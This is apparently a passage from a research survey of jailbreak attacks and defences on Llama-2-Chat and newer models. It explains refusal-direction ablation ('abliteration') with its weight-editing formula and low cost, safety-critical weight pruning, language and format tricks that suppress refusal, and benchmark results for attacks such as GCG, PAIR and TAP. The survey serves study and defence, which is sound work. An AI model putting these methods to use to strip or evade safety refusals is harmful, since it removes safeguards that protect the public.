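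A third approach makes use of the large influence of early tokens. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin every reply with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. In one version, the reward depended only on whether that decision was right. Llama 3.1 8B's average share of safe answers rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent on five sets of conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several messages. The share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 10 to 20.4 percent on one test and from 30 to 54.4 percent on another.

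When Ma and colleagues forced the model's decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before training. This dependence on a few early words is useful to a company that controls how its model runs, but users of an open-weight model can write the decision themselves.

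## Refusal as a direction in the model's activations

Someone with a model's weights can change its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a request and answering it. Researchers tried this on Llama-2-Chat in 2023, and a follow-up study in 2024 found that removing a single direction from the activations suppresses most refusals in many chat models. The method does not require an adversarial suffix or harmful answers to train on.

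### Activations and the residual stream

A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text. Llama 2 turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers: 32 in the 7B model, 40 in the 13B and 80 in the 70B. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

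$$\tilde x_i^{(l)}=x_i^{(l)}+\text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big),\qquad x_i^{(l+1)}=\tilde x_i^{(l)}+\text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde x_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, then processes each token separately. Each adds its output to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

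Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in this space. A direction is a vector $\hat r$ of length 1, and the dot product $\hat r^\top x$ gives the amount of it in an activation $x$. If activations had only two numbers, $(3,4)$ would contain 3 units of the direction $(1,0)$. A researcher who knows the direction for a concept can measure how strongly a text activates it, or change its amount in the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

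### Steering vectors in 2023

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), an early study of such directions, proposed studying models through them instead of through single neurons and their connections. Its first author, Andy Zou, had also led the work on GCG. The researchers gave a model texts that differed in one concept, recorded the activations and fitted a direction to the differences. They did this for honesty, emotion, power-seeking and harmlessness, among other concepts. Using the honesty direction to make a model more honest raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

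Two months later, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested a similar idea on Llama-2-Chat 7B and 13B. An earlier steering method had only been tried on GPT-2 XL, and they wanted to know how steering interacts with RLHF. They took multiple-choice questions and gave the model each one twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed a certain behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at that letter:

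$$v=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in\mathcal D}\big[a(p,c_+)-a(p,c_-)\big]$$

Here $a(p,c)$ is the activation at a chosen layer for question $p$ and letter $c$. The two prompts differ only in the letter, so most of what the model represents about the question cancels out. To steer the model, the researchers added $\alpha v$ to the activation of every token after the prompt, using a positive $\alpha$ to increase the behaviour and a negative one to reduce it.

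"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested refusal as one of seven behaviours. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-Chat 13B gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Adding the refusal vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. In free text, the vector had almost no effect. GPT-4 rated how strongly the 7B model's answers showed refusal on a ten-point scale, and the average was 4.62 both with the vector added and without it, and 4.60 with it subtracted. The vector for accepting correction from humans did affect free text, with averages from 2.30 to 4.70, so the weak effect was specific to refusal and a few other behaviours.

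Vectors computed from the Llama 2 7B base model also steered the chat model, especially in the middle layers. This suggests that Meta's fine-tuning preserved much of the base model's way of representing these behaviours. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) later applied the same method to refusal in all three sizes of Llama 2.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector shifts the activations by the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. Subtracting 3 units of the direction $(1,0)$ turns $(3,4)$ into $(0,4)$, but it turns $(0,4)$ into $(-3,4)$, which may be unlike anything the model normally computes.

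### Finding and removing the refusal direction

Panickssery had also suggested looking for a refusal direction, and Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso first looked for one in Llama-2-Chat 7B. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including all three sizes of Llama-2-Chat and models from the Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families.

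They derived the direction from whole requests instead of answer letters:

1. Give the model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and record its activations at the template tokens between the user's message and the answer. At these tokens the model has read the entire request but has not yet written anything.
2. For each layer and each of these tokens, compute the mean activation on harmful requests, $\mu$, and on harmless ones, $\nu$. The difference $r=\mu-\nu$ is a candidate.
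3. Test the candidates on other requests. Select the one whose removal suppresses refusal most, provided that adding it causes refusal and removing it hardly changes the response to harmless requests.

They excluded candidates from the last layers, where removing a direction might simply stop the model from writing the first word of a refusal.

With $\hat r=r/\lVert r\rVert$, removal subtracts from each activation its projection on the direction:

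$$x'=x-\hat r\,\hat r^\top x$$

In the two-number example, removing the direction $(1,0)$ from $(3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$. An activation that is already $(0,4)$ doesn't change, whereas subtracting a fixed vector would change it. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token. To cause refusal, they added $r$ at a single layer, giving $x'=x+r$.

The same removal can be a permanent change to the weights. Every component that adds to the residual stream does so through a weight matrix $W$, which can be replaced by

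$$W'=W-\hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

To see why the two are equivalent, suppose the stream so far contains none of the direction, so that $\hat r^\top x=0$. A component with input $t$ then adds $Wt$, and removing the direction from the sum gives

$$(x+Wt)-\hat r\,\hat r^\top(x+Wt)=x+(W-\hat r\,\hat r^\top W)\,t=x+W't$$

For the direction $(1,0)$, the edit sets the first row of every such matrix to zero, so no component can write to the first number. If the edit covers every component from the first layer on, the direction never appears in the activations.

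Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals across the 13 models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers that contained a refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the share that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled safe fell from 97 to 15 percent. Fine-tuning the same model on 243 harmful examples lowered these shares to 0 and 8 percent, so it was slightly more effective but required harmful answers as training data. Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a 70B model would cost less than $5 in computing.

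Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction can also prevent refusal, so the link between the two is causal and not just a correlation.

The edited models remained about as capable as before. Llama-2-Chat 70B's MMLU score went from 63.0 to 63.1, and the 7B model's went from 47.5 to 46.8. TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models, perhaps because many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which safety-trained models answer more cautiously. Removing the direction did less damage than subtracting the vector. Llama-2-Chat 7B's average loss on its own answers to harmless requests was 0.118 before any change, 0.126 after removal and 0.460 after subtraction.

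Arditi and colleagues also compared base and chat versions of four models. In both, activations pointed more in the refusal direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to connect a distinction the model learned in pretraining to the act of refusing, rather than create the direction itself. This fits the evidence that safety training makes fairly small changes. However, the direction might represent harm or danger, since it already separates harmful from harmless text in base models, and the researchers acknowledged that its meaning was unclear.

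### The effect of the default system prompt

These experiments used no system prompt. To compare their weight edit with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, which requires each model's default system prompt. Anyone with the weights can leave that prompt out, so the researchers tested the edited models with and without it. The table gives the attack success rates.

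| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 22.6 percent | 79.9 percent |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 6.9 percent | 61.0 percent |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 4.4 percent | 62.9 percent |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 percent | 74.8 percent |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 percent | 74.8 percent |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 percent | 79.2 percent |

With the prompt, the edit was less effective on Llama-2-Chat than GCG, which reached 28 to 36 percent with a separate suffix for each request. Without the prompt, the edit was far more effective than GCG was with it.

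The wording of the system prompts does not seem to explain the difference. Meta's prompt rules out harmful content, while Qwen's only says that the model is a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Meta's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the rates hardly changed, at 75.5 percent for the 7B model and 78.0 percent for the 14B. They then tried 12 system prompts on both 7B models. The average rate on Llama-2-Chat was 30.0 percent with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7 percent and 5.9 points on Qwen. Llama-2-Chat seems to follow system prompts about safety more closely than Qwen does, although nobody has established which part of its training is responsible.

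Removing the refusal direction left most of Llama-2-Chat's safety intact when the model ran with its default system prompt. Without the prompt, the edited models of all three sizes answered most of the requests. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen, so results from one family did not reliably predict results from the other, even though the same edit works on both.

The results also show that a single direction does not account for all of Llama-2-Chat's safe behavior. The direction accounts for most refusals of requests sent without a system prompt. But the edited weights are identical in both columns and prevent the direction from appearing at all. The system prompt must therefore make the edited model safer in some other way.

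### How a suffix affects the direction

Arditi and colleagues also examined why adversarial suffixes work, using Qwen 1.8B Chat rather than Llama-2-Chat. They made 100 suffixes with GCG and found one that worked on many requests. They then ran 128 harmful requests through the model three times: alone, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

The activation at the last token was highly similar to the refusal direction for harmful requests alone, and it remained so with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the harmful request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mainly to the suffix.

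This is a plausible account of how one suffix suppresses refusal in one small model. The researchers wanted to study more suffixes but had trouble finding ones that worked across requests and models. The result also appears to conflict with the earlier work on representation engineering, in which Zou and colleagues found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, which researchers tested in 2025.

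### Safety-critical weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied weights rather than activations. They investigated which weights safety depends on in Llama-2-Chat 7B and 13B.

One of their methods gives each weight $W_{ij}$ an importance score, averaged over a set of example answers $x$:

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb E_x\,\big|\,W_{ij}\,\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal L(x)\,\big|$$

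where $\mathcal L(x)$ is the loss on the answer. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1 on that example.

Some of the weights that score highest on refusals may serve general language ability, which a model also needs to write a refusal. Wei and colleagues therefore computed the scores twice, once on the model's refusals of AdvBench requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers. They selected the weights that ranked high on refusals but not on ordinary answers, which made up about 3 percent of the model.

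Setting the selected weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90 percent, while the average score on six general tests stayed nearly the same. The judge checked only for refusal phrases, so some of the answers it counted as successes may have been useless. A second method split each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks, and got a similar result by removing the about 2.5 percent that mattered for safety but not for other tasks.

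Wei and colleagues found that freezing these critical weights helped only against small amounts of harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that safety does not depend entirely on them. With more fine-tuning, the model stopped refusing even though the frozen weights had not changed, presumably because fine-tuning changed other weights in ways that bypassed them.

The 3 percent amounts to more than 200 million weights in the 7B model. The edit by Arditi and colleagues changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, but removes only one direction from each. Both experiments show that refusal can be separated from most of a model's other abilities, but not that it has a single location. Wei and colleagues also tested only one model family.

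### One direction or several

Later research questioned whether refusal has only one direction. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averaging activations. According to the summary by Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, they found that refusal depends on concept cones with several dimensions. A cone contains every mixture

$$r=a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_kb_k,\qquad a_1,\dots,a_k\ge 0$$

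of a few basic directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$. On this view, the difference between two averages is one useful direction among many. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily independent, since changing one can alter the effect of another.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) report finding a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Under a jailbreak, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

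Ifebi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they translated harmful requests into 18 languages. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate rose from about 8 percent in widely used languages, such as English and Spanish, to over 70 percent in languages with less training data. A simple classifier using the model's activations could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, but the harmful requests did not activate the refusal direction strongly enough to cause a refusal. However, each harmless request was a copy of a harmful one with the harmful phrases replaced, so the classifier may have learned to recognise particular words rather than harm.

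The format of a question, like its language, can suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The model refused many of the questions without answer options, but almost none when it had to pick a letter. For questions that it usually refused, the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 without options and 0.035 to 0.038 with them. For harmless questions, it was about 0.03.

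The 2023 steering vector for refusal may have had almost no effect on free text partly because Panickssery and colleagues computed it from multiple-choice answers. If such questions barely activate the refusal direction, the vector would contain little of it. This explanation is uncertain for Llama-2-Chat, because the effect of the multiple-choice format was much weaker and noisier in Qwen3 8B, the second model that Epifantsev and colleagues tested.

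In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 types of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some types concerned crime or hate speech. Others had nothing to do with safety, such as refusals of requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the assumption that it has a body.

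The directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and some pairs were close to 0. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. One direction produced remarks about not being human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced warnings about illegality.

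At the steering strengths used in the main results, the models refused nearly everything, so those results alone could not show a difference between the directions. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths, which is better evidence that the directions act like a single control.

Removal gave a less simple picture. Joad and colleagues took requests that the models normally refused and counted how many they no longer refused after the removal of one direction:

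| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5 percent | 14.1 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Most effective single type | 73.5 percent | 39.1 percent | 14.1 percent |
| Mixture of all 11 types | 87.1 percent | 69.5 percent | 81.1 percent |

One direction could therefore still remove most refusals in all three models, but only if the researchers computed it from a broad mixture of requests. Arditi and colleagues used only examples and tests about harm, which would have hidden this difference.

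Joad and colleagues looked for the reason with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features. They found a small set of features common to all 11 types and many others specific to one or a few. Their results fit a model in which refusals share a core but differ in their causes and forms. None of the three models was a Llama-2-Chat model, so it is unclear how far this structure applies to the models on which the work began.

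### Removal on newer open models

Users of open models soon adopted the weight edit, calling it abliteration, and programmers wrote tools to automate it. The December 2026 study of gpt-oss-120b as an agent also suppressed refusals by steering the model's activations. Researchers have meanwhile tried to make models resistant. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several such attempts, including one that trained Llama 3 8B while removing its refusal direction, which reduced the attack's success rate from 53 to 10 percent. Defences against fine-tuning were much less effective against abliteration. On Llama 3.1 8B, a search over 96 variants of the edit still succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time.

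The developer of a newer tool claimed that removing directions works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. The tool's method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), adjusts each selected weight matrix so that the output on harmful requests becomes more like the output on harmless ones. It does this without looking for a direction.

Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same developer. One pair consisted of two small Qwen models. Young edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with ARA, under the same search budget and the same limit on how much the model could change. A classifier counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, with the direction-based methods averaged.

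| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, the newer model's refusal rate ranged across pairs from 1 point below the older model's to 37 points above it. Newer models were not consistently harder to edit, and in three pairs the newer model already refused more before editing. On the small models, results varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Young ran each search on the larger models only once, and among those pairs only the OLMo increase clearly exceeds this variation.

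The increase for Gemma came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The newer model retained 49.3 points more refusal on those requests, but 6.8 points less on four public test sets.

Part of the resistance may come from the models' design rather than their safety training. Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each component before adding it to the residual stream, so the usual weight edit does not remove the direction completely. When Young corrected one of the methods for this, refusals fell by a further 19.9 points on Gemma 4 31B and 7.5 points on Olmo 3.1 32B. The rescaling explains little of the difference between the two OLMo models, which the correction reduced only from 61.4 to 57.0 points.

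Olmo 3.1 32B still refused between 42 and 68 percent of the requests after the direction-based methods, but only 10.8 percent after ARA. A version that someone else had edited and published refused 0.7 percent. For Qwen3.8 27B, the lowest refusal rate in the study was 14.0 percent, and a published version refused 1.4 percent. Many of the refusals that remained in Young's experiment were therefore due to the method and the limited search, and a more persistent attacker could have removed them.

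## Llama-2-Chat beside other models in the same tests

A result on Llama-2-Chat is a good guide to other models only if they respond to attacks in much the same way. Comparing figures from separate papers cannot show whether they do. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) cites an earlier study in which suffix attacks succeeded up to 92.4 percent of the time on a 13B Llama 2 model. In *HarmBench*, GCG succeeded 28.0 percent of the time on Llama-2-Chat 13B. Both numbers can be correct, because papers use different requests, judges and attack settings. It is fairer to test many models with the same attacks and judge every answer by the same rule.

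### HarmBench

*HarmBench*, from February 2024, was the first large comparison of this kind. It tested 18 attack methods on 33 models, 9 of them closed. Its developers wrote 510 harmful requests: 200 short "standard" ones in the style of AdvBench, 100 with a passage of background text, 100 for copyrighted text, and 110 with an image.

In each test, the attack method turns a request into one or more prompts, the target model replies, and a classifier decides whether the reply carries out the request. The model writes up to 512 tokens, always picking the most probable next token. The table gives attack success rates on the standard requests for four model families. The PAIR attack uses a second language model to write and revise jailbreak prompts, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten ones with a genetic algorithm.

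| Model | No attack | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.0 percent | 7.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 34.5 percent |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.5 percent | 15.0 percent | 0.0 percent | 28.0 percent |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0.0 percent | 7.5 percent | 1.0 percent | 36.0 percent |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 percent | 65.5 percent | 89.5 percent | 90.0 percent |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5 percent | 59.0 percent | 82.5 percent | 87.0 percent |
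| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0 percent | 38.0 percent | 74.5 percent | 80.5 percent |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 12.5 percent | 66.0 percent | 89.4 percent | 87.0 percent |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 percent | 58.0 percent | 62.5 percent | 79.5 percent |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 percent | 51.5 percent | 64.5 percent | 83.5 percent |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 percent | 54.5 percent | 31.5 percent | not tested |

Llama-2-Chat was unusually hard to attack for an open model of its time. The 7B and 13B versions had the two lowest average attack success rates of all the open models in the study. GCG, the strongest attack on them, worked about a third of the time, compared with at least four fifths of the time on the other three model families.

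The developers concluded that success rates vary widely between model families but little within them, so how a company trains its models matters far more than their size. This holds better for averages over several attacks than for any single attack. For example, AutoDAN worked half as often on Qwen 72B as on the smaller Qwen models. When GCG was used to find one suffix for many requests, its success rate on Llama-2-Chat fell from 20.0 percent at 7B to 8.7 percent at 13B and 5.5 percent at 70B.

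### Where the difference between families comes from

The versions of Vicuna and Orca 2 in the study were built on the same Llama 2 base models as Llama-2-Chat. At 7B, GCG succeeded on 90.0 percent of standard requests to Vicuna and 56.0 percent to Orca 2, compared with 34.5 percent to Llama-2-Chat. Since the models shared the same pretraining, Llama-2-Chat's extra resistance must come from what Meta did after pretraining.

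Reinforcement learning for safety does not seem to be enough on its own to make a model refuse harmful requests reliably. Baichuan 2's developers also used a harmlessness reward model, yet GCG worked on more than 80 percent of requests to both sizes of the model. Starling 7B, a version of OpenChat 3.5 with added RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, answered 65.0 percent of the standard requests with no attack, compared with 50.5 percent for OpenChat. These results make preference training itself a less likely explanation for Llama-2-Chat's resistance, and the amount or content of Meta's safety data a more likely one.

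Part of the lead may also come from Meta's default system prompt. HarmBench's rules call for this prompt, and it greatly reduced the effect of removing the refusal direction. *HarmBench* did not report Llama-2-Chat's results without the prompt, so how much it contributed to the ranking is unknown.

Among closed models, Claude was closer than GPT to Llama-2-Chat in how often attacks succeeded. PAIR succeeded on 38.5 percent of standard requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 35.6 percent of those to Gemini Pro and 2.0 percent of those to Claude 2. The Claude and Gemini figures include the effect of filters that the researchers could not switch off. However, attacks on both Llama-2-Chat and the GPT models worked best for misinformation, while attacks on Baichuan 2 and Starling worked best for chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

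### Resistance to one attack

A ranking by GCG alone would have put another model first. The developers trained a 7B Mistral base model against GCG, in a method they called R2D2. During training, GCG kept updating a pool of suffixes $s$, and the model learned to minimise two losses on them, along with an ordinary loss on harmless conversations:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x,s)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{toward}}=-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,s)$$

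Here $t$ is the compliant opening that GCG optimizes for and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The first loss makes the compliant opening less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely.

GCG then failed on every standard request, but PAIR still succeeded 57.5 percent of the time. TAP, a related method that explores several lines of prompts at once, succeeded 76.5 percent of the time. On Llama-2-Chat 7B, PAIR succeeded 7.5 percent of the time and TAP 5.5 percent. Llama-2-Chat was therefore unusual in resisting many kinds of attack fairly well, including kinds that Meta had never trained it against.

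*EasyJailbreak* (2024), a software framework released a month after HarmBench, gives a similar ranking. Across 11 attacks, the average success rate was 31 percent on Llama-2-Chat 7B, 37 percent on the 13B model, 33 percent on GPT-4, 57 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74 percent on Qwen 7B and 88 percent on Mistral 7B.

Llama-2-Chat 7B and GPT-4 had similar averages, but individual attacks often had very different success rates on the two models. One attack succeeded on 63 percent of requests to GPT-4 and 2 percent of requests to Llama-2-Chat 7B. Another succeeded on 2 percent of requests to GPT-4 and 51 percent of requests to Llama-2-Chat 7B. Some of this difference may come from attacks that need a model's weights, because these could be tried on GPT-4 only with prompts made on another model. Even so, a researcher could not have relied on the models' similar overall robustness to predict an attack's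 success on GPT-4 from its result on Llama-2-Chat 7B.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

By 2026, most of the attacks in these studies were old. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that turns a paper about an attack into working code in an average of 28 minutes. They used it to reproduce 30 attacks, none of which used gradients, then tested them all on ten models using AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The models included Llama-2-Chat 7B, Llama 3 8B, two versions of Claude and OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1.

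Under each original paper's conditions, the reproduced attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of only 0.26 percentage points, though individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. In a test on five attacks, giving the agents the original code as well as the paper raised the average success rate from 66.5 to 86.3 percent. Details that a paper leaves out can therefore affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of model does.

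The average success rate over the 30 attacks varied enormously:

| Model | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8 percent |
| GPT-4o | 74.5 percent |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.4 percent |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5 percent |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.1 percent |

gpt-oss-120b was the most robust of the ten, so Llama-2-Chat 7B was easier to attack than the best newer open model. Its position among the others is less clear. Fang and colleagues also give averages for groups of attacks, which imply that the five models missing from the table had a combined mean between about 50 and 66 percent. Llama-2-Chat 7B is one of those five, but its own rate could lie well outside that range.

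Many attacks worked on both old and new models. Twenty of the 30 succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models, and the strongest succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on eight. But attacks that worked on an older model did not always work on a newer one. Every attack succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while six, including TAP, never succeeded on GPT-5.1. One attack from 2025 succeeded 94 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and 100 percent on Qwen3 14B, but never on gpt-oss-120b.

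The best kind of attack also depended on the target. Against GPT-4, methods that revise their prompts in response to the model's answers succeeded 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for methods that try many random variants. Against GPT-5.1, the random methods did better, succeeding 50.9 percent of the time compared with 26.8 percent for the methods that revise their prompts. An attack developed on Llama-2-Chat may therefore suit that model well but not be the strongest choice for another.

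A low average attack success rate can also obscure a serious weakness. Half of the attacks never succeeded on gpt-oss-120b, but one that hides the request in a puzzle succeeded 82 percent of the time. Someone who tested the model with only a few popular attacks could easily have missed this weakness.

### Seven newer open models

In November 2026, Niloy and Rahaman ran a smaller comparison of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They left out Llama-2-Chat but included three models from the Llama 3 generations. Each model received 250 prompts, split equally among plain requests, role play, hypothetical stories, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests in codes or unusual spelling. The researchers ran each prompt once, with random sampling.

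The results agree with *HarmBench* on model size and partly on model families. Larger models tended to be somewhat more robust, but with only seven models the trend was not statistically significant. According to the main judge, attacks succeeded on 17.2 percent of prompts to Llama 3 8B, 18.4 percent to Llama 3.1 8B and 30.8 percent to the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral 7B was the easiest to attack, at 62.0 percent, as expected from its high rates in the 2024 studies.

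These results also match Jailbreak Foundry's finding that no kind of attack works best on every model. Codes and unusual spelling had the highest overall success rate, 62.3 percent, but hypothetical stories worked better on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. These figures depend heavily on how the judge defined success.

### How a change of judge changes the result

Niloy and Rahaman scored every answer twice. The first score came from a rule that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase or had fewer than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. The second came from a language model, Phi-4 14B, which labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The main results count both harmful and partly harmful answers.

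The case of Llama 3.1 8B shows how much this matters:

1. The simple rule counted 102 successes in 250 answers, or 40.8 percent.
2. Forty-nine of the 102 were ordinary refusals. The model had written words such as "can't" with a curly apostrophe, while the list of phrases contained only straight ones. Without them, 53 successes remain, or 21.2 percent.
3. The language model counted 46 harmful or partly harmful answers, or 18.4 percent.
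4. It labelled only one answer fully harmful, which gives 0.4 percent.

The model's answers were identical in all four cases. The change of judge also altered the ranking:

| Model | Simple rule | Harmful or partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8 percent | 17.2 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8 percent | 18.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6 percent | 62.0 percent | 8.8 percent |

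Llama 3.1 8B was the least safe of the seven models under the simple rule, and much less safe than its predecessor. But the two Llama models were about equally safe according to the language model's labels, and Mistral was far less safe than both.

The second judge, Phi-4 14B, is better but not reliable enough to settle the ranking. It received only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it was also one of the seven models under test. The researchers had not yet compared its labels with careful human ones, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

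### Judges and stock refusals

Llama-2-Chat 7B can make a phrase-matching judge look more accurate than it is. In the study by Qi and colleagues, nearly all of the model's refusals began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so a short list of phrases would catch them. A researcher who checked the list on this model might trust it on another that refuses in different words. The judge would count each refusal it missed as a successful attack, which would make Llama-2-Chat look safer by comparison.

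*HarmBench* compared six judges with human labels on 600 answers, and tested five of them on three sets of unusual answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that four of the judges got right.

| Judge | Human labels | Refuses, then complies | Unrelated harmless text | Harmful text on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 69.9 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| Llama Guard | 66.9 | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
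| GPT-4 with the prompt from PAIR | 88.4 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 93.4 |

Phrase matching counted most of the unrelated harmless passages as successful attacks because they contained no refusal. The classifier did best overall, but its developers designed the test and used it to select the answers that people labelled.

Researchers disagree about Llama Guard as a judge, the model Meade and colleagues used for their suffix experiments. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) used newer Llama models as judges, including Llama Guard 2, after an earlier comparison had rated Llama Guard best. *EasyJailbreak* measured Llama Guard's accuracy at about 80 percent. The model recognised 64.3 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of the failed ones.

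Such errors make models look more alike. If the true success rate is $a$, a judge with these error rates would report on average

$$\hat a = 0.643\,a+0.054\,(1-a)$$

True rates of 90 and 10 percent would appear as about 58 and 11 percent, and the gap between the models would shrink from 80 points to 47. The models would stay in the same order only if the judge made the same errors on every model. The curly apostrophes made its errors differ between models, so Llama 3.1 8B appeared less safe than Mistral.

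In HarmBench's tests, success rates measured by phrase matching changed by up to 30 percent depending on how many tokens the models generated. HarmBench now allows 512 tokens and JailbreakBench allows 150 by default, so their results are not directly comparable.

### Repetitive and easy requests

Because AdvBench's 520 requests cover only 58 distinct behaviours, its results are less precise than they look. With 520 independent requests, a success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of

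$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{520}}\approx 2.2\ \text{percentage points}$$

With 58, it would be 6.6 points. The true figure is somewhere in between, because two wordings of the same request can still get different answers. A five-point difference between two models on AdvBench may therefore be due to chance.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) tests eight attacks on a 7B Llama 2, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the common selection of 50 varied AdvBench requests. This selection removes most of AdvBench's repetition, but with only 50 requests, an attack success rate of 50 percent still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

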